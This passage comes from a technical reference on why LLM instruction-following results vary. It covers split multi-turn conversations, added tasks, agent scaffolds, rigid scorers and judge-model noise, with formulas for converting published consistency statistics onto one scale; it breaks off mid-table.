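Repeating a split conversation can change the wording and the context as well as the tested model's random draws, so it is not a run in the sense used here. The simulated user may reveal the shards in a different order and in different words. The model's own replies also become part of the context for its next reply, so an unlucky draw in the first turn can affect everything that follows.

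Laban and colleagues varied the temperatures of the simulated user and the tested model separately, using 40 instructions and running each 20 times. The table shows unreliability in points.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 | GPT-4o at temperature 1 | GPT-4o at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
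| Split, user at temperature 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Split, user at temperature 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

With GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, lowering the simulated user's temperature too reduced unreliability from 51.0 to 30.5 points. Much of what looked like the model's unreliability therefore came from variation in the user's messages. For GPT-4o, the user's temperature made little difference. These figures are rough, as expected with 40 instructions. For example, with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1, unreliability was lower with the user at 0.5 (31.7) than at 0.

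About 30 points of variation remained with both temperatures at zero, compared with 3 to 7 points for a single message. The researchers attribute this to rounding differences whose effects build up over the turns. Rerunning only the last reply from a saved conversation would show how much variation arises in that reply, but every repetition in this study restarted from the first message.

The simulation seems fairly sound. The researchers inspected 200 conversations and judged that simulation errors had affected the validity of about 2% of them, far too few to explain the drop in average scores.

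### Do models misread what the user wants?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that scores fall but dispute the explanation. They argue that a model trained to be helpful behaves reasonably when it guesses early. The guess suits an average user, but the actual user wants something else and doesn't say so. The model may then treat the user's next fragment as approval of its earlier answer. On this view, larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent.

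To test this, they added a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the model that answers. The mediator follows written rules, which another language model derived from five examples per task. Each example pairs a failed conversation with a successful single message. The table gives average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| Model | Complete instruction | Split over turns | Split, with mediator |
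|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss (calculated for this reference). This is good evidence that a model does better when it works out the request before answering it. The problem also persisted in newer models than those in the original study. Liu and colleagues put the shards in a fixed, logical order, so a confusing order of details can't be the main cause.

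Their stronger claim, that the information is missing, does not fit the experiment's design. Information is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has revealed every shard, and models do well when they receive the same shards in one message. The mediator works from the same conversation. Its rules may help it interpret the user, but they don't contain the details of a new task. Liu and colleagues themselves observe that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only about three points, which supports this observation.

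The experiment can't show that models misread the habits of individual users, because the benchmark has only one simulated user. The rules may describe only how that simulation behaves.

Liu and colleagues also found that the mediator made results more consistent over five runs, and infer that the instability came from ambiguity rather than randomness in the model. But the higher scores would have come with greater consistency whatever the cause.

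In another reply, *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) blame the way a conversation presents every turn as equally important. Their method scores each shard for relevance to the task, labels it "confirmed" or "uncertain", and shows the model the whole labelled history before its final answer. Scores rose for all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, and unreliability fell for seven. The labels may not explain these improvements, since the method also restates the user's requirements together at the end, which helped in the original study too. In one worked example, the method labels the user's actual question "uncertain".

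### Formatting instructions next to another task

The multi-turn studies mostly measure whether an answer is correct. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, measured compliance directly, using 90 IFEval prompts that cover 15 kinds of formatting instruction. The study kept each prompt's original wording and added a neutral sentence after it asking the model to complete a second task as well, such as a trivia question, a school maths problem or a news summary. The table shows strict compliance with the formatting instruction.

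| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

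Compliance fell in all 18 comparisons, so adding tasks generally lowered it. The individual figures are less certain. The 95% confidence intervals for five maths problems are about 25 points wide, and DeepSeek-V3.1 complied more often when given three problems than when given one.

Results for individual instructions also differed widely from the average. When Mittal added one maths problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with an instruction to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points. Llama's compliance with a request for JSON fell by the same amount, while o4-mini's rose slightly. All three models kept following bans on particular words. Context therefore changed which instructions failed (σ²(ic)), and the pattern differed between models (σ²(mic)). The exact sizes of these changes are unreliable because there were only six prompts of each kind.

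Mittal compares this to human prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. A model can apply a ban on commas at every token, but it can add a closing phrase only after generating hundreds of other tokens. Ambiguity may be a simpler explanation for some of these failures. When a prompt contains two tasks, it is less clear whether the phrase should end the first answer or the whole response, or whether the JSON should include the second answer.

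Mittal also tried a prompt that put the formatting instruction under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, above the level with no added task. However, this prompt left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. With a trivia question, for example, responses averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. The prompt also reworded the instruction. Because of both changes, the comparison doesn't show how much the reminder helped.

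Additional constraints also compete with an instruction. Given five formatting constraints and no maths problem, o4-mini met all five in 55% of responses. Adding three maths problems lowered this to 32.5%. If the constraints were independent, a joint rate of 55% would mean that o4-mini met each one about 89% of the time (calculated for this reference), compared with 100% when it had only one constraint.

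### Length, position and the system prompt

In Mittal's experiment, five maths problems did more harm than a news article, even though the news article produced the longest prompts, averaging about 890 tokens, and the maths prompts had fewer than 400. The maths problems led to the longest responses, so response length may matter more than prompt length. Some of those responses may also have reached the 2,048-token limit and stopped before a required closing phrase.

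The summarizing task in the multi-turn study involved tens of thousands of tokens in every condition. GPT-4.1 scored 26.5 with the original instruction, 26.8 with all the shards in one message and 13.3 with the documents spread over turns, so length alone can't explain the loss. The position of the documents also seemed to matter. After eight turns, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from the last turn and 8% to documents from the second. These percentages show which documents the models used, and position might affect instructions differently.

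The best evidence against a general effect of context comes from system prompts. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the same user messages under five system prompts. One was the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." Another was a detailed guide to the relevant scientific profession, typically almost 5,000 tokens long, with mostly irrelevant advice. Across nine sets of science questions, accuracy averaged 0.6 points lower with the guide than with the one-sentence prompt (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). A guide to an unrelated profession gave nearly the same accuracy as the matching one.

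The guide did more harm when the model worked as an agent on 60 bioinformatics problems. Averaged over three runs, the model solved 46.7% with the guide and 56.7% without it. However, the system sent the guide again at every step, which used up part of a fixed token budget. Agents with the guide ran out of tokens or time in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 without it. Among attempts in the first run that finished within budget, the success rates were almost identical, so a test without such a limit might have found no effect.

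Kassis measured accuracy rather than compliance, and none of the system prompts conflicted with the questions. The result counts against the idea that any extra text does harm, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a system prompt that contains competing instructions about response format.

### Agent scaffolds

An agent's scaffold can change the prompt without the user seeing it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another added a critic that reviewed the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered them in separate calls, and combined the results. The benchmarks measure properties such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), not instruction following,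 but the results show how scaffold effects can vary.

Over 60,112 responses, the average safety score was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with the tool loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Differences between scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variance in single responses, but that figure excludes interactions between scaffolds and other factors, such as the model. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, effects that largely cancel in an average. Together, all the terms that involve scaffolds account for about 3.3% of the variance, more than twice the 1.5% due to overall differences between models (calculated for this reference).

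Some of the map-reduce effect comes from the scaffold changing the question, usually by removing the multiple-choice options before passing the parts on. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for Llama 4.

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient to find out whether an average over all benchmarks and scaffolds ranks models dependably. The analysis treated models as the objects of measurement, and benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets with four levels each. It included five models, because a sixth lacked results on one benchmark. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

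Taken at face value, 0.251 means that the standard deviation is about 2.6 percentage points for the models' universe scores and about 4.5 points for the error in each average (calculated for this reference). Such an average would rank the models poorly. But the interval also includes values near zero, which would make the ranking worthless, and values high enough for a good test. The estimate also depends heavily on which data Gringras included: it was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0 on the data before exclusions.

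This study's interval is too wide to show whether safety averages are reliable. That uncertainty is still a reason not to base a decision to release a model on this average, as Gringras argues. Different models did well on different tests, and this interaction between models and benchmarks was the largest component, at about 59% of the random variance. The low estimate is therefore not evidence that scaffolds are the cause.

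The interval is wide mainly because it is based on only five models. Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, with repeats allowed, so a typical draw contained only three or four different models. Using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the estimated coefficient to 0.51, but estimating it with much more confidence would require more models.

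## The case that the scoring method creates the inconsistency

Researchers observe compliance only through a scorer's judgment of it. Suppose a model picks the right option for two wordings of a multiple-choice question, but answers "B" to one and "I would go with the second option" to the other. A program that looks for a single letter passes the first response and fails the second. The model then seems sensitive to wording, even though it chose the same option both times.

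### How scoring errors can look like an effect of wording

Let p(w) be the true compliance probability for wording w. Let β(w) be the share of compliant responses that the scorer wrongly fails, and α(w) the share of non-compliant responses that it wrongly passes. The observed pass rate is

q(w) = p(w)(1 − β(w)) + (1 − p(w))α(w)

Suppose a model follows an instruction in 90% of its responses to each of two wordings, and the scorer never passes an incorrect response. If the scorer passes every correct response to the first wording but fails half of those to the second, the pass rates are 90% and 45%, and the whole gap comes from the scorer.

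This can only happen if the error rates differ between wordings. If α and β are the same for both, then

q(w₁) − q(w₂) = (1 − α − β)(p(w₁) − p(w₂))

Scoring errors that don't depend on the form of the response make individual verdicts less consistent. They can also make a real difference in pass rates look smaller, but they can't create one. To blame the scorer for a gap in average scores, a critic has to show that its errors depend on the form of the response and that the prompt's wording changes that form.

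Automatic scoring errors are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. Rule-based checkers of maths answers almost never pass a wrong answer, but in one comparison they recognized only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. An audit, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), found that two configurations of the same checking library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of identical cases.

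### Twelve templates and two scorers

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reading and mathematics, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates kept the question but changed things such as the introduction, the option labels or the requested answer format. The models always chose the most likely token.

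For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid scorer takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's choice, without using a written answer. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counts the words that the response shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". The alternative scorer was a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and checked whether the response matched the reference answer.

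On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would also score 25%. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range was probably 1.7. This correction was calculated for this reference.)

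Rankings of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Rigid scorer | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

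The middle column is the fair comparison, because the rigid scorer covered only the four open models on the first three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the judge raised the correlation for those four to only 0.50. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because they are stronger and stay near the top with any template.

Rigid scoring did as well as the judge on MATH, where the scoring program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The problem is therefore crude rules, not the use of code. It affects older models as well as newer ones. For Llama 2 7B, the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8.

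In an MMLU example from Messing, one prompt variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off as a result. Counting these as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance in the estimated score to 70%, but Messing excluded the variant because it changed the answer format. The below-chance scores that Romanou and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B with padded prompts may be another example.

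### What human markers found

To check the judge, three students marked 3,600 of the answers, covering 50 questions from each benchmark in all twelve templates. Each benchmark's answers came from a single model. The students agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.90), as did their majority verdict with the judge (0.92). Agreement with the judge was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed little better among themselves there. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a person when it had a reference answer.

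The same marks show how much inconsistency remains when the scoring is good. At least one template produced a different verdict from the others on 27% of questions overall and on 48% of those in GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues describe the effect of templates on correctness as minimal, which is true of the averages but not of individual answers. Depending on the benchmark, between 21% and 33% of the variance in verdicts came from differences between answers to the same question (calculated for this reference from the published kappas). Gains and losses largely cancelled out, as they did in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

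Rigid scoring explains most of the swing in Gemma's average accuracy, but not the changes that human markers also found. Some of those changes may be run-to-run variation, because there was only one response per template.

### Judges differ from one another

A judge model avoids rigid matching but adds its own variance. Messing had three judge models rate the safety of 141 items from the AILuminate benchmark, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. In the November 2026 version of the analysis, the choice of judge accounts for 43.8% of the variance, the interaction between items and judges for 16.7%, and the interaction between prompts and judges for 12.4%. Prompt wording on its own accounts for less than 0.5%.

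These shares appear to refer to the average score, which divides the judge component by three and the prompt component by five. The different divisors can't explain why the prompt share is so much smaller than the judge share, because even before averaging, the prompt component would be only about a fiftieth of the judge component (calculated for this reference). The prompts here were instructions to the judges, so the low prompt share doesn't show that wording matters little to a model under test.

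Collecting more responses doesn't remove a judge's bias. Messing's simulation used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of responses. With 100 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate. With 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they were narrower but still centred on one judge's results.

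A judge that is equally strict with every model adds only to the absolute error, so it changes the models' scores but not their ranking. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found nearly this pattern on 258 tasks in which agents use images and software tools. Three judges scored the same records of the agents' work. Qwen 3.5-27B's success rate was 34.9% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged it and 47.3% when Qwen 3.5-397B did, but the judges' rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. The Qwen judge also favoured Qwen agents somewhat. It scored them 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, compared with 1.3 points higher for other agents, and a bias of this kind can change a ranking.

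### The same judge on the same responses

Ma and colleagues also measured how much a single judge varies. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the same records of work by two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6, three times, so any change had to come from the judge. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70.

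These figures show that judge noise can be of the same order as the total variation between runs. Taken literally, they mean that the judge caused most of the apparent run-to-run variation for GPT-5.4 and more than all of it for Kimi 2.6. The Kimi 2.6 result is impossible, and arises because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The experiment also implies that about 3% to 5% of verdicts changed when the judge rescored the same record (calculated for this reference, assuming independent errors).

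Noise of this size matters most when models are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini score 200 fixed instances per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the range across models, but similar to the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. Other judges can be much less stable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) repeated judgements of MT-Bench responses and found chance-corrected agreement of only 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1, well below the usual target of 0.8.

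### Judges of instruction following

Judging is harder without a reference answer. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains responses to 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total. People labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter *e*, and the response ends with "a lone tree".

The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label for 85.8% of constraints. A judge that always answered "met" would have done almost as well, scoring 85.0% (calculated for this reference), because people labelled 555 of the constraints as met. The judges caught some failures, but they called partly met constraints "met" more often than "partly met".

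The researchers also tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed the same when they reran it, rearranged or reformatted its prompt, or reworded or reorganized the response. People had confirmed that the changes to the responses didn't affect which constraints the responses met. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Second run | Changed judge prompt | Changed response |
|---|---|---|---|
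| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The last column shows errors that could be mistaken for an effect of wording, because the form of the response changed while its compliance did not. If a study finds that rewording an instruction changes 10% of a judge's verdicts, the judge's errors could account for much of that 10%. Their effect on average scores may be smaller, since Lee and colleagues found that such changes often corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

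*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) found much steadier verdicts. Four models each judged 320 outputs from simulated human-resources software 90 times at temperature zero, and repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. The judges' explanations varied much more. When they checked a word limit, their most common word count appeared in only 19% of repeats for performance reviews and 30% for career statements.

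Shergadwala concludes that the judges were inventing evidence to support a verdict. A simpler explanation is that they count badly but the errors often don't change the verdict, since counts of 185 and 192 both satisfy a 200-word limit. Outputs just above and just below the limit would be a better test. The study also measured only whether verdicts were stable, not whether they were right. Its advice to use code for anything code can check and judges for qualities such as tone is sound under either explanation.

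A judge's strictness can also depend on the type of agent it is judging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when it judged coding agents, but accepted near-matches when it judged research agents. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed well with people on several checks of coding agents' behaviour but struggled to judge instruction following, which required tracking every action through long logs. A measured drop in compliance over a long agent task could therefore come partly from the judge failing to track the agent's actions.

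### When the format is the instruction

The main evidence for blaming rigid scoring comes from tests of whether an answer is correct, where a judge should ignore the answer's form. A judge of instruction following can't always ignore form, because the user may have asked for a specific one.

Five of the twelve multiple-choice templates used by Hua and colleagues require a particular form of answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The judge is told that only the final selected answer matters, so a bare "B" passes. This is sensible in a science test, but it means an answer can pass without following the instruction. The rigid scorer didn't check for the required sentence either, because it used only probabilities. The study therefore can't show whether compliance with the format varied between templates.

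The same choice arises with IFEval's strict and loose scores. Loose scoring ignores bold and italic marks or an extra opening or closing line if that lets a response pass, so it can never give a lower score than strict scoring. The table shows the 2023 results.

| Model | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Instructions, strict | Instructions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
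| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

At the prompt level, about 10% of GPT-4's strict failures passed under loose scoring, as did about 7% of PaLM 2 S's (calculated for this reference). Bold type or an extra opening or closing line therefore did not cause most failures.

Some of the failures that loose scoring excuses are real. If a developer asks for the entire output in JSON and the model starts with "Sure, here it is:", loose scoring can pass the response, but the developer's software may be unable to read it. If the instruction is to end with an exact phrase and add nothing after it, loose scoring can remove the last line and, with it, the words that broke the rule. Zhou and colleagues accept that loose scoring probably passes some non-compliant responses, and recommend it only as a complement to the strict score.

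Researchers still report both. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, adds another rule to its version of IFEval that gives a response zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, regardless of which explicit constraints it meets. The post that repeats "sleep" 400 times would fail under this rule. Scores from this version are therefore not directly comparable with scores from the original IFEval.

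The scoring rule could matter more in IFEval++, where one wrong verdict is enough to fail a whole case. Dong and colleagues used strict scoring, and GPT-5's score was 17.5 points lower when it had to pass all ten prompts in a case than when it had to pass only the original. If a tenth of its 4.1% strict failures on the originals were harmless, as the GPT-4 figures suggest, about 0.4% of its responses would be harmless failures. Over ten prompts, these would account for at most about four of the 17.5 points (calculated for this reference). The estimate is rough because the altered prompts may produce more such failures than the originals. Applying the loose rule to the saved responses would measure the effect directly, without new runs.

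### Code checks that repeat the same mistake

A program gives the same verdict each time it checks the same response, so it adds no noise between repeats, but it can be wrong every time. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, a language model wrote a check for Markdown formatting that required a heading, a list and emphasized text. Human reviewers relaxed it to accept any one of the three. They also found a check for JSON that counted words, so an overlong response would have failed two constraints instead of one.

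Such a mistake lowers scores without making a model look inconsistent if it affects all conditions equally. The faulty Markdown check would probably affect them unequally, because a long report is likely to contain a heading, a list and some bold text, while a short reply may have only a heading. A request for brevity in the prompt would then seem to stop the model from using Markdown.

The scoring method is much less likely to create the inconsistency when it is a simple count. Zhan and colleagues applied the same word counter to every phrasing of their request for exactly N words, and compliance differed by about 21 points between two of them. The counter could cause that gap only if it miscounted responses to one phrasing far more often than responses to the other, which is unlikely for a program that counts the text between spaces.

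## What published results show when put on one scale

The studies in the last four sections report inconsistency in different statistics, including pass rates, reliable@k, outcome consistency, kappas and shares of variance. Simple formulas convert most of these into one quantity, the variance of pass-or-fail scores for the same prompt or instruction. But they can't make up for a comparison missing from a study's design. For example, if a study ran each wording only once, no formula can separate the effect of the wording from variation between runs. The conversions below, and the figures derived from them, are this reference's own calculations from published numbers.

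| Study | What varied | Runs of each prompt | What the published results cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Instructions, runs | 50 | The instruction from its wording and context |
| Dong and colleagues | Instructions, rephrasings, added constraints, altered requirements | 1 (10 for the original prompts on four models) | Rephrasing from run |
| Romanou and colleagues | Questions, typos, padding, personas, paraphrases | 1 | Wording, context and run |
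| Faghih and colleagues | Questions, paraphrases | 1 | Paraphrase from run |
| Hua and colleagues | Questions, templates, scorers | 1 | Template from run |
| Haase and colleagues | Models, prompts, runs | 100 | A prompt's general effect from its effect on one task |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Tasks, runs, paraphrases, tool faults, data formats | 5 | Paraphrase from run |
| Laban and colleagues | Instructions, one message or several turns, runs | 10 | The model's sampling from the simulated user's wording |
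| Messing (AILuminate) | Responses, judges, judge prompts, temperatures, runs | 8 | Anything about how the tested model would respond next time |

None of these studies varied instructions, paraphrases and contexts while also repeating every prompt. Haase and colleagues separated the effect of prompts from variation between runs most clearly, but they used only one task, finding uses for a plastic bottle. The four minor variations (a rewording, a formatting change, a new order of information and added typos) produced about the same originality as the baseline. Originality rose when prompts included a creative persona, hints for exploring other domains or a warning against generic ideas. The 36% of variance in originality that they attribute to prompts is therefore mostly an effect of prompting strategy, and is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrase.

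### The conversion formulas

If a prompt has compliance probability p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), which equals p − p². Averaged over prompts, p is pass^1, or ordinary accuracy, and p² is pass^2. Therefore

mean within-prompt variance = pass^1 − pass^2

This difference is the chance that a first run passes and a second fails, which is half the chance that two runs disagree.

The outcome consistency of Rabanser and colleagues, C, averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), rearranging gives

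mean within-prompt variance = (1 − C)/4

The observed rates p̂ come from only a few runs, which makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. Multiplying the converted value by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, removes this bias. With five runs, a consistency of 0.60 converts to 0.10, which the correction raises to 0.125, so two runs would disagree on a quarter of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint misstated this calculation, so conversions should start from the final version.

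Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. If a is the average pass rate, two verdicts on the same question disagree with probability 2 × (within-question variance), and two unrelated verdicts disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). The twos cancel:

1 − κ = within-question variance / a(1 − a)

The denominator is the total variance of a pass-or-fail score. Apart from a small correction for the limited number of questions, κ is therefore the share of that variance that lies between questions, and 1 − κ is the share within questions.

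The same formulas work when a study changes the wording instead of repeating the prompt, but the result is then a *within-instruction* variance, which can contain both σ²(w:i) and σ²(r). Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score cannot be converted this way because it uses only average accuracies.

### Rephrasings in IFEval++

To apply the first formula to IFEval++, we need to know which prompts enter reliable@2. Dong and colleagues define reliable@1 as accuracy on the original prompt, so reliable@2 for rephrasings requires the original and one rephrasing to pass. Their definition does not specify which of the three rephrasings is used. Accuracy minus reliable@2 is the chance that the original passes and the chosen rephrasing fails. This equals the within-instruction variance if originals and rephrasings are equally difficult on average.

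| Model | Original passes | Original and one rephrasing pass | Within-instruction variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 0.026 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 89.6% | 0.025 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 83.4% | 0.042 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 80.4% | 0.039 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 53.0% | 0.086 | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 47.5% | 0.105 | 43% |

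GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B appear equally inconsistent, since rephrasing changes the verdict on about 5% of instructions for both. But their parallel-forms correlations, which are 1 minus the share in the last column, are 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for Llama. Llama's is higher because it also fails some instructions in every wording, and these steady failures raise its total variance. A reader who saw only the correlations would conclude that Llama was more dependable, although it fails nearly twice as many of the original prompts.

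Two types of constraint can have similar within-case shares even when prompts from the same case disagree far more often for one than for the other. Dong and colleagues break down the results of six strong models by type of constraint, apparently averaging over all ten prompts in each case. When the whole response must be in capital letters, the average pass rate is 79.7%, and all ten prompts pass in 38.7% of cases. When the response must include a title, these figures are 99.1% and 96.0%. Fitting the model described below to these results gives a within-case share of about 71% for capitals and 72% for titles. However, the within-case variances are about 0.11 and 0.006, so two prompts from the same case disagree 23% of the time for capitals and 1% of the time for titles.

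The figures for single models are based on few test cases. For GPT-5, 14 of the 541 cases passed in the original wording and failed when rephrased. For Llama, 13 did. With counts this small, the true rate for GPT-5 could be from about 1.4% to 4.3%, and the range for Llama is almost the same. This comparison could therefore miss a twofold difference in how sensitive the two models are to rephrasing.

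### Testing the conversion

The published scores for four prompts provide a check. Suppose that compliance probabilities vary between instructions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that each wording is an independent draw with its instruction's probability. This is the *beta-binomial model*. If w is the within-instruction share, set s = w/(1 − w), α = as and β = (1 − a)s. The chance that k wordings all pass is then

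a × (α + 1)/(s + 1) × ... × (α + k − 1)/(s + k − 1)

For GPT-5, s is 1.95 and α is 1.87. The predicted reliable@4 is 0.959 × (2.87/2.95) × (3.87/3.95) × (4.87/4.95), or 89.9%, and the observed value is 90.4%.

| Model | Predicted reliable@4 | Observed reliable@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.7% | 77.8% |
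| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.5% | 41.4% |

The predictions are close, but all six are too low. The first rephrasing lowers each model's score more than the next two do, even allowing for the weakest cases failing first. The original prompts may be easier than their rephrasings, since IFEval has been public since 2023 and models may have trained on its exact prompts, a risk that Dong and colleagues also mention. The beta curve might also have the wrong shape.

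If the originals are easier, the subtraction overstates inconsistency by half the difference in average accuracy. A one-point difference would lower GPT-5's within-instruction variance from 0.026 to 0.021. Fitting the model to accuracy and reliable@4, without reliable@2, gives 0.024 for GPT-5 and 0.017 for Llama. The near-tie between their variances is therefore fragile, but their coefficients remain about as far apart as before, with within-instruction shares of 62% for GPT-5 and 23% for Llama.

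### Rewording compared with rerunning

Dong and colleagues compared ten runs of one prompt with ten different prompts for four models, which mixes the effect of wording with other changes. The beta-binomial model lets us make the comparison using only the rephrasings. If average accuracy at temperature 1 is the same as in the main test, we can find the curve that reproduces each model's pass^10 and use it to calculate the within-prompt variance.

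| Model | Variance from rephrasing, temperature 0 | Variance from rerunning, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.068 | 0.067 |

All four differences between the two columns are smaller than the sampling error in the rephrasing figures alone, which is 0.007 to 0.011. The estimated pass^4 values are also close to the published four-prompt scores. For Llama, four runs of the original prompt would all pass in an estimated 88.1% of cases, while the original and three rephrasings all passed in 88.9%. The figures are 77.6% and 79.5% for Qwen3-8B, and 74.1% and 74.5% for Qwen3-4B.

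For these models, rephrasing an instruction changed the verdict about as often as running the same prompt again would have. This weakens the case that paraphrase is the main source of inconsistency in IFEval++ and suggests that the much lower scores on all ten prompts come mainly from the distractors and altered requirements.

The result depends on the average assumed at temperature 1. The actual average may have been somewhat lower than at temperature zero, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If it were two points lower, the rerun variances would fall to 0.015, 0.045, 0.051 and 0.061, in the order of the table. They would still be at least 60% of the rephrasing variances.

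### Why temperature zero complicates the comparison

Subtracting the second column from the first would give the effect of wording if each response at temperature zero were like a random draw from the model's responses at temperature 1. The first column would then equal σ²(w:i) + σ²(r), and the estimated effect of wording would be close to zero.

But *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most likely token, is not a random draw. Messing points out that it hides the spread of responses that sampling would show, and that in long chains of reasoning it can commit the model to early choices that are untypical of its other answers. It can make the difference between two wordings of one instruction look larger or smaller, as three invented cases show.

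| Compliance probabilities when sampling | Possible greedy results | True variance between wordings | Apparent variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
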